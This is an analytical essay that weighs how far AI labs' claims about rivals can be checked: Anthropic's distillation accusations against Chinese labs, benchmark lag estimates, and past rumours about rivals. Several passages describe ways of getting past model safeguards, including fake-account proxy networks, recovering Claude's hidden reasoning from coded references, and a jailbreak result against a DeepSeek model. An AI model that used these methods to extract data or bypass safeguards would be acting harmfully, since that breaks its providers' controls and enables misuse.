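The outline supports the identity of the labs better than the request totals. Chinese labs reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. Anthropic describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. To attribute 13 million requests to MiniMax, Anthropic must have separated MiniMax's traffic from everyone else's. It says it can recognize distillation by its repetition, since variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds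 of coordinated accounts. That is a sensible test, but a business that runs the same task on a million documents would also send repetitive prompts, and Anthropic gives no error rate.

In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to US senators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports the figures as 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Then came the September report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them:

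| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic doesn't give an overall total, but its figures for five firms add up to about 190 million messages, so Hindustan Times was right to report more than 180 million in five months. Those months run from Xiaomi's traffic in March to Alibaba's in July, and most of the labs were counted for only part of that time. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the messages. DeepSeek's total is much smaller than Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gives no totals for the other two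 labs, SenseTime and MiniMax, even though MiniMax had the largest total in February.

Outsiders can check published numbers for contradictions, starting with Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the September report must be missing from the June count. At the peak rate Anthropic reports, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 122 million would take about 41 days, but only 37 days of June and July remained after the news of the letter. Either the June count stopped well before Anthropic sent the letter, or the company later attributed to Alibaba some traffic that it had missed or assigned to someone else. Neither would imply wrongdoing, but in the second case the totals depend heavily on an attribution process that was still changing. Anthropic doesn't reconcile the figures. It also doesn't explain how the 25,000 accounts reported in June relate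 to the "nearly 5,000" in the first of Alibaba's two main pools, and it gives no size for the other pool.

It is also unclear how much of the traffic was training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges. If the 23 million includes forwarded requests, some of them may have served only to answer customers. Alibaba used Claude for ordinary research and engineering as well as for harvesting its reasoning.

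Anthropic is more open about technique in its September report than it was in February. It explains, for instance, that Claude returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full text in a new session. Anthropic has evidently decided that some security-sensitive detail is safe to share. But when it discusses who was behind the traffic, it says less about individual labs than it did in February. In a section of the same report on a Chinese network of fake dating apps, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and software package names that a security researcher could look up, but it provides no such list for any distillation campaign.

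Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold some details, because proxy services often use login credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and publishing those accounts would expose the victims. That doesn't justify every omission. For example, Anthropic says that MiniMax runs a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, but doesn't name the shell company. Anthropic does disclose that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which complicates its own case.

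### What governments have added

Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Nobody appears to have examined the logs and reported publicly on whether they support Anthropic's conclusions, so this sharing does not seem to count as data shown to a third party. METR has done a similar review of Anthropic's claims about its own research.

The US government has endorsed the accusations in general terms. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by PC Gamer, said the government "has information" about industrial-scale campaigns by entities mainly in China. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of interactions since at least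 late 2024. The targets included OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude.

Five of those six names also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies add StepFun and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so they did not simply copy Anthropic's list. The overlap is some corroboration, but weaker than an independent investigation would provide, because the labs had been giving the agencies information. The agencies' "millions of interactions" is also much less precise than Anthropic's figure and cannot confirm it.

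According to Lawfare, Google has also reported an attack, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Google's claim is an assertion that includes a number, though the number is small compared with Anthropic's.

### The replies, and evidence from elsewhere

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article cites Tian Feng, who once led a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance, and noted that the whole industry uses distillation to make models smaller. Anthropic agrees that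 distillation is common and legitimate, but its complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's point doesn't address.

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. But at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They made no concrete commitments.

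The companies' silence is weak evidence. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions in July over covert distillation on an industrial scale, so a Chinese lab has good reason to keep quiet whether or not it did what Anthropic says.

Anthropic did not accuse ByteDance, but the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July that they would not use distillation to improve their models and that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times. The remarks come from a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase. Still, his admission makes little sense unless he believed that competitors were benefiting from distillation.

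The best evidence that anyone can check comes from Chinese researchers themselves. In a report carried by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using two of OpenAI's models to generate training material in various languages, which they refined, scored and used to train smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a larger Qwen model. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models, subject to exceptions. These papers make it hard to deny that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs. They don't establish the fraud that Anthropic alleges, because the work they describe didn't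 require 25,000 fake accounts.

Outsiders can also compare the models. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Anyone can run such a test on an open-weight model, but the result is ambiguous. The web is full of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, and a model trained on enough of it may pick up their habits, or even their names, even if its developer never queried them. DeepSeek gave *Nature*'s reviewers much the same explanation. A convincing test would need a comparison group of models trained on similar web pages without distillation, and it is hard to be sure that such models exist.

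Anthropic's findings about Moonshot and DeepSeek also raise the possibility that some tests of their online services measured Claude, if the companies secretly passed some customers' requests to it. Only tests of the downloaded weights avoid this problem.

### What evidence of copying leaves open

The accusations of distillation concern rivals' conduct, and the evidence for them is fairly good. Using them to support claims about a rival's capability, timeline or intentions is more problematic.

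Anthropic writes that Alibaba used the harvested transcripts to distill Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic's logs record what Claude sent out, but not what Alibaba put into Qwen. Anthropic may have seen more than that, because Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build their training infrastructure and may have shown it their code, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. Hindustan Times reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. That suggests that even a few days of DeepSeek's traffic in July could have been useful, but not that it would make a large model as capable as Claude. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but gives no figures.

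Even people with inside knowledge disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American labs get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

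Logs can occasionally help with timelines. Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could predict roughly when the model would appear and what it would be good at. If it had given someone that prediction at the time, outsiders could now judge how much its logs reveal about a rival's plans. Chen and Zhang report that Anthropic made a much bolder claim in its June letter, that distillation was helping China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Yet Anthropic wrote in September that it had not observed any attempts to distill Mythos. The logs don't show that the claim is right, but it could still be, since skills learned from a weaker Claude model may carry over.

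Rivals' intentions are even harder to establish. The September report includes some direct evidence. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees gave up on one Claude model and switched to targets whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. But Anthropic acknowledges that it is guessing about Xiaomi. It says Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial of its own model to attract conversations that it could replay through Claude. Anthropic suspects this because most of the copying began just as the trial was ending.

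The US agencies also make claims about the Chinese government's role. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports their judgment that the government was probably aware of the campaigns. According to CyberScoop, they take the scale of the copying as a sign that it is a critical part of China's industrial policy. Reuters found that government documents encourage distillation for use in manufacturing but do not instruct anyone to distill American models. Chinese developers have recently been asking their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. Their questions make it quite likely that officials know about the campaigns by now, but companies carrying out a state plan would presumably not need to ask.

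### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic makes its broadest set of claims about Chinese rivals in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May. It describes one future in which the US has a commanding lead in AI and another in which China is level or close behind, and asks for tighter controls on chips and action against distillation to bring about the first. The main claims rest on very different kinds of support:

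| Claim | Support that Anthropic gives | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | A test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Yes; anyone can download the DeepSeek model |
| Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | An analysis of both companies' roadmaps | Yes, in time |
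| Chinese labs use smuggled or restricted American chips | Criminal charges over $2.5 billion of servers; press and government reports | Partly |
| US models are at least several months ahead | Unnamed estimates, which it calls uncertain | Yes, for released models |
| Chinese labs stay close because of chip loopholes and distillation | Evidence that both happen, but no measure of their effect | Not from what it provides |
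| Closing the loopholes may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | No calculation | No |
| Transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 | Scaling trends and AI's growing role in research | Only by waiting |
| The Communist Party would have had first access to a model like Mythos, had a Chinese lab built one first | Stated as a fact | No |

Claims about chips and published models have the strongest support, while the forecasts used to argue for acting now have the weakest. Almost none of the weak claims appear to depend on a secret source. They are mostly opinions about the future, which readers can easily mistake for inside knowledge when they come from an insider.

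Anthropic also treats evidence from China unevenly. When executives at Chinese labs say a chip shortage is holding them back, it accepts this as confirmation that export controls work. But it suggests that Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy. They may well be, though executives who want more chips have motives too. If Anthropic accepts the statements that fit its view and explains away the rest, no Chinese statement could count against that view.

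Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the paper most sharply in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares it to religious dogma, justified by "exclusive access to divine wisdom". He worries that policymakers who don't know the field will defer to Anthropic about when transformative AI is coming, and then accept the emergency measures that follow from that date. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls look much worse, because they push China to build its own advanced chips and it would have time to succeed.

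Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread slowly. He found that electricity took decades to transform armies, and he expects AI to take that long too. Anthropic claims that a military could put a new AI capability into the field in weeks. Ding checked the source and found that it discusses the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have shrunk to weeks, which is thin support for a general rule. He concedes that the claim about first access to a Mythos-like model has some validity, because China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities, but he notes that it is unclear whom those rules cover.

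Some of his other points are weaker. Ding accuses Anthropic of moving its date for transformative AI, since Amodei wrote in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027. But Anthropic wrote in the paper that it expects such systems to *have arrived* by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier date. On distillation, Ding doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books should be the one to complain. This may be a fair remark about hypocrisy, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba engaged in distillation. He also overstates Anthropic's refusal to consider opposing evidence, because Anthropic raises the objection in the paper that export controls might spur Chinese innovation, and argues against it.

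The best reply to Ding builds on a reader's comment under his post. If AI systems start to improve themselves, the slow spread of electricity may be a poor guide, and Ding gives that possibility little space. Labs also have exclusive evidence about whether AI systems are improving themselves, since they can watch their own models do research. METR reportedly calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the pace of progress had nearly doubled, which suggests that the inside knowledge Ding mocks is at least partly real.

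That reply works only for Anthropic's claims about its own progress. Watching Claude improve gives the company no special insight into how quickly the Chinese army would adopt a new model or what the Communist Party would do with it. Ding has spent years studying how technologies spread through economies and armies, and he probably has better evidence on those questions.

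## Testing a claim against public measurements

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's logs, but they can look up how a released model scored on a test and when it came out. With that data for enough models, anyone can estimate how far one developer trails another without asking either of them.

### Computing a lag

The most convenient source is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles it. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

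To find China's lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and works out how long it has been since the best American model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Take 20 April 2026, the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. The scores Epoch AI published that May include these:

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
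| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Adding the one-point tolerance to Kimi's score gives a threshold of 152.60. GPT-5 is below it and Gemini 3 Pro is above it, so the American frontier passed the threshold on 18 November 2025. The lag from then to 20 April 2026 is 153 days, or five months.

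Five months is at the low end of the range these scores support. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the right score to count from. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways to handle this: count from the American model with the next higher score, count from the one with the next lower score, or draw a smooth line through the scores. Counting from GPT-5, which scored a little below Kimi, gives 256 days, or more than eight months. On a straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the American frontier would have reached 151.60 in late September 2025, almost seven months before Kimi did. scaling01 prefers the smooth line, which seems right for forecasting because it depends least on when any one model was released.

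A gap in points can jump while the lag in months barely changes. On the day it came out, Kimi K2.6 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. That widened the gap to almost 8 points but lengthened the lag by only three days.

### Independent estimates

By the method above, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with an average of seven months.

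For open-weight models, Epoch AI reports a shorter lag of four months, averaged over January to May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference comes largely from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI refitted the index on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those reruns. This rule favors the open-weight model, and the lag rises to six months if that model must have the higher score. The average gap over the same period was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Quoting only the four-month lag therefore means choosing the smallest of three estimates from the same data.

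Several testers examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. CAISI, the American testing centre, also tested mathematics, science and software for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it cannot have tested Claude by mistake. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

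| Tester | Subject of the test | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Composite index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Attack on a whole network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

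So the same model can be judged two months behind or seven. Z.ai's own figure is the least credible. CAISI's PortBench tests how well a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The test is private, so developers cannot have trained on its questions. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. But on a well-known public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91%.

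DeepSeek's V4-Pro was further behind, trailing the frontier by about eight months overall according to CAISI. On AISI's short tasks it was five months behind, but in the network attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier for hacking. AISI's summary of "4 to 7 months" therefore slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

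AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap narrowed. In October 2026, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months on hacking. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. These figures don't show that the gap widened again, since the two organisations used different tests.

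Other late-2026 estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months and ChinaTalk six to seven. ChinaTalk takes Epoch AI's figure as its baseline, though, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison, since it belongs to an agency that, by CAISI's own account, aims to advance American leadership in AI. But its hacking result for GLM-5.2 matches the British one.

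### Why the gap was 3 percent in October and nine months in November

On 9 October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned of a lag of up to nine months. Both reports could be right, because a percentage gap and a time lag are different measures.

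China Daily took its 3 percent figure from Bloomberg Intelligence and does not name the index behind it, so readers can't convert it to another measure. It also cites Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent for March 2026, which is easier to analyze. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that this figure comes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of 1,464.

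But the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would become 8.4% without any change in the models. By the usual formula for ratings of this kind, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small edge in everyday use, and it has no fixed relation to months. Percentages are also arbitrary on Epoch AI's index, where an 8-point gap is about 5% of the leader's score but nearly seven months of progress. On the Intelligence Index, Tom's Hardware reports 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts the Chinese model 28% behind.

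The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argues that chip controls and defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine, but shows no calculation. It also presents Epoch AI's six to seven months as a gap "in intelligence", though Epoch AI had measured only hacking. The two articles also describe different moments. By late November, American labs had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had changed its index in a way that set Chinese models back slightly.

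Accounts of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, were equally mixed. It "practically matched" Anthropic's most advanced model, according to *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in El Financiero. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models on hacking. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts at building an exploit, it never ran its own code on a target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

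Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most got full marks for function. A test that nearly every model passes can show which is cheapest, but not which is ahead. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

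A reader who sees a figure for the gap between labs should check whether anyone measured it and, if so, which models it compares, on which test, and on what date.

### When the rival is American

The leading American labs are so close together that measuring the gap in months is not very informative. The frequency of lead changes is more useful. Epoch AI has counted 17 changes at the top of its index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A leading lab could have correctly said "a rival will soon pass us" at almost any time in that period, so the statement provides very little information.

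If we assume that a leader is equally likely to lose the top spot in any week, the recorded median of seven weeks means that half of all leaders lose it within seven weeks and three-quarters within 14. About 8% still hold it after 26 weeks, so the chance of losing it within six months is roughly 92%.

That figure is too high for a claim about rivals, because a lab can also overtake itself. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models since September 2024 begins with OpenAI's o1-mini, which OpenAI's own o1 displaced after 96 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead 104 days later and lost it to OpenAI's o3 after 16 days. If labs overtake themselves in half of all changes, the median time until a rival takes the lead is about 14 weeks, and the chance of that happening within six months falls to 72%. Both percentages are rough, because the list is short and the time each model spent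 in the lead varies widely.

### Chips, spending and release dates

Evidence about resources can test the part of a claim that scores do not cover, which is whether the rival could keep up its pace. The US has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection for 2026 in which the five biggest American cloud companies spend $764 billion, largely on data centres and the equipment in them, and China's four main players $102 billion. (His site is a weak source, but the figure is at least in line with the rest.)

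Individual chips also differ in speed and memory. Tom's Hardware lists 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, and 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when it is running models. The Nvidia chip has twice the memory and can read it about five times as fast. Even so, the scores contradict the claim that China *cannot* be close because it lacks chips.

Release dates are better evidence for timelines. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. K2.5 followed 82 days later, K2.6 83 days after that, and K3 after another 87. Someone who knew only the first three dates could have predicted in April 2026 that the next Kimi would appear around mid-July. The index scores for the first three models rise by 6 points in 165 days, or about 13 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier, so Moonshot kept pace over those months but did not gain. These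 numbers would have been a good reason to doubt a lab that claimed in April that Moonshot was about to overtake it.

A change in a lab's usual release schedule is also informative, though it is easy to read too much into it. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it can get fewer advanced chips, after the US tightened its rules on renting them out through data centres elsewhere in Asia. A delayed model might be weaker than planned, or it might be as capable as planned.

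### What public data miss

All these lags are measured between release dates. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short, because the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, since there is evidence that Chinese labs rush to release their models. The two months are the author's own estimate, and no public data can confirm it. If two American labs both hold models back, the measured lag between them could be too long or too short.

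The choice of benchmarks matters about as much. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The paper also acknowledges that private tests can make open-weight models look worse than they are, because testers often rent the models from outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host may be badly configured. CAISI guarded against that by first reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores on its own servers.

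Epoch AI's published scores can change when it re-estimates its index. In its December 2025 table, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 144.60 points, about two fewer than OpenAI's o3. In the May 2026 table, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 146.46 and o3 has 147.27, although neither model had changed. Under Epoch AI's one-point rule, the re-estimate moved DeepSeek-V3.2 from "behind o3" to "level with o3". Anyone who uses the index in a forecast should specify which edition will settle it.

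Distillation might also raise scores more than it raises ability. A distilled model could do well on questions like the ones it saw in training and badly on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible but unproven, and a model trained less on hacking would show the same pattern.

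Some capabilities have no public test. None of the measurements above shows whether a model could replace a lab's research staff, the capability on which Anthropic's duty to delay depends. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight labs will repeat the recent jump in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Some of the report is in a classified annex, so the public can't judge how much evidence supports the warning.

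### A starting probability for Lab A

Lab A estimates that if it waits, Lab B has a 70% chance of matching Lab A's unreleased model within six months. An outsider can work out their own estimate from public evidence alone.

Suppose Lab B is the strongest Chinese lab. To catch up with Lab A, it has to make up both its lag behind the public frontier and Lab A's private lead over that frontier. If the private lead is two months, as ChinaTalk guesses, Lab B can catch up in six months only if its lag is four months or less. Estimates of the lag from 2026 range from a little over three months to about eight, with one projection of nine. If every lag between three and nine months is equally likely, the probability of four or less is one in six, or 17%. It would be 33% if Lab A's private lead were one month, and close to zero if it were four. The 17% is probably too high, because Lab A's forecast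 requires an equal or higher score, and stricter definitions of catching up produce the longer lag estimates.

The chance that some rival takes the lead within six months was 72%. If Lab B is one of three equally strong American rivals, it takes the lead at a third of their combined rate, which gives it a chance of about 35%. The chance that Lab B matches Lab A's score is higher, because it can do that without leading the field, and around 50% seems a fair starting estimate.

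Lab A has said it would wait if its estimate were below 40%. On public data alone, it would wait if the rival were the Chinese lab and release if it were the American one. In the Chinese case, the decision depends entirely on the evidence Lab A won't show, which has to raise the probability from 17% to 70%. That evidence matters much less in the American case, because an outsider who had never heard of Lab A's engineer would already put the probability above 40%.

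Some other claims labs make have no such starting point. Benchmark scores and release dates can show that Moonshot released a strong model in July, but not whether Moonshot copied Claude to build it, or whether anyone in Beijing wants to reach AGI first. They help only a little with unreleased models. If Lab A had claimed only that Lab B would have such a model in-house within six months, an outsider could use the chance of a release as a minimum probability for the claim, but couldn't tell how much higher the true probability was.

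## How earlier claims turned out

Benchmarks and release dates can't show what a rival intends or is keeping in-house, but that information sometimes comes out later. Former employees talk to reporters, lawsuits force companies to hand over emails, and old forecasts reach their target dates. Outsiders can then compare what a lab's leaders said or believed about a rival with what happened.

### The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

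In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They explain in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman and repeatedly to Altman himself.

They also reported that from 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build artificial general intelligence on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that Altman made similar claims in several meetings. When officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He promised to supply proof but never did.

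Altman's claim was fairly easy to check for one about a foreign government's secret intentions. The original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and a Chinese equivalent would have needed a huge budget and a good share of the country's AI researchers. American intelligence agencies were also much better placed than Altman to look for it.

According to Kanchwala, officials found no evidence that the project existed. Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan to Pit World* reports that one official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman had made it up. But both quote an official as saying only that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", and Altman could have used it that way while believing it. There is good evidence that he couldn't support the claim, but weaker evidence that he invented it.

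Altman may have heard an exaggerated account of the national AI plan that the Chinese government published in July 2017, which aimed for world leadership by 2030. That plan was a public industrial policy covering AI in general. Eight years later, The Wire China argued that China was still not racing to AGI. It dated American talk of such a race to the release of ChatGPT, five years after Altman began briefing officials.

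Altman had long compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. Marantz told WNYC that Altman had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to Elon Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Marantz said Altman cast China as the Nazis when discussing national security and Google as the Nazis when discussing business. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed national competition to government officials, but stressed the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to audiences worried about safety. An official who heard only one version could not have known that the rival changed with the audience.

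OpenAI's leaders had also considered how fear of a rival country could help them raise money. In 2017, co-founder Greg Brockman proposed what staff called the "countries plan", in which OpenAI would play world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma that made refusing to fund OpenAI "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting. The plan is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that China was already racing to build AGI, since someone who believed that would be unlikely to want to sell China the technology. But Brockman proposed the plan and Altman made the claim about China, so they may have disagreed.

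OpenAI disputes this story. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* quotes the company calling that description "ridiculous" and saying that staff had only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, though *The New Yorker* says it reviewed documents from the time. OpenAI's denial covers only the countries plan, not the report about what Altman told intelligence officials.

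Farrow came to think that Altman often believes what he says when he says it. If so, officials could have learned very little from how convinced he seemed. His claim was not borne out, and the officials were right to ask for a source.

### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

In another case, a rumour about a rival was at least partly true. A Reuters report carried by Inside Retail draws on four people familiar with the events. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to rush out one of their own. One of the four recalled suddenly feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Its officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumour seems to have brought the launch forward by three or four months.

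The rumour was right about what Anthropic could do. Anthropic later said that it had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. This account flatters Anthropic, but OpenAI had heard about the project months before Anthropic released anything, which gives some support to the claim that Anthropic already had a chatbot.

OpenAI needed to ship in two weeks only if Anthropic was about to release its chatbot, Claude. Reuters describes no Anthropic plan for a launch in late 2022. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT had by then removed much of the reason for holding it back. This suggests that no launch was imminent in November, although Anthropic may have wanted to launch and lacked the chips or staff to serve customers. If people at OpenAI had heard only that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, then the rumour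 was accurate and they assumed the urgency themselves.

OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT also made it impossible to test later whether Anthropic would otherwise have released a chatbot within months, as OpenAI feared. Suppose Anthropic would have kept Claude private for another year if nobody had released a chatbot. Then OpenAI's fear was mistaken, but ChatGPT changed Anthropic's plans and Claude came out within months. Anyone who looks only at the dates will think OpenAI was right. This is why Lab A's forecast needed one figure for releasing and another for waiting.

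ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI. These results don't show that the decision was justified, because ChatGPT would have been just as successful if the rumour had been false. Anthropic did have the rumoured capability, but it probably wasn't about to launch, though nobody can now settle that question.

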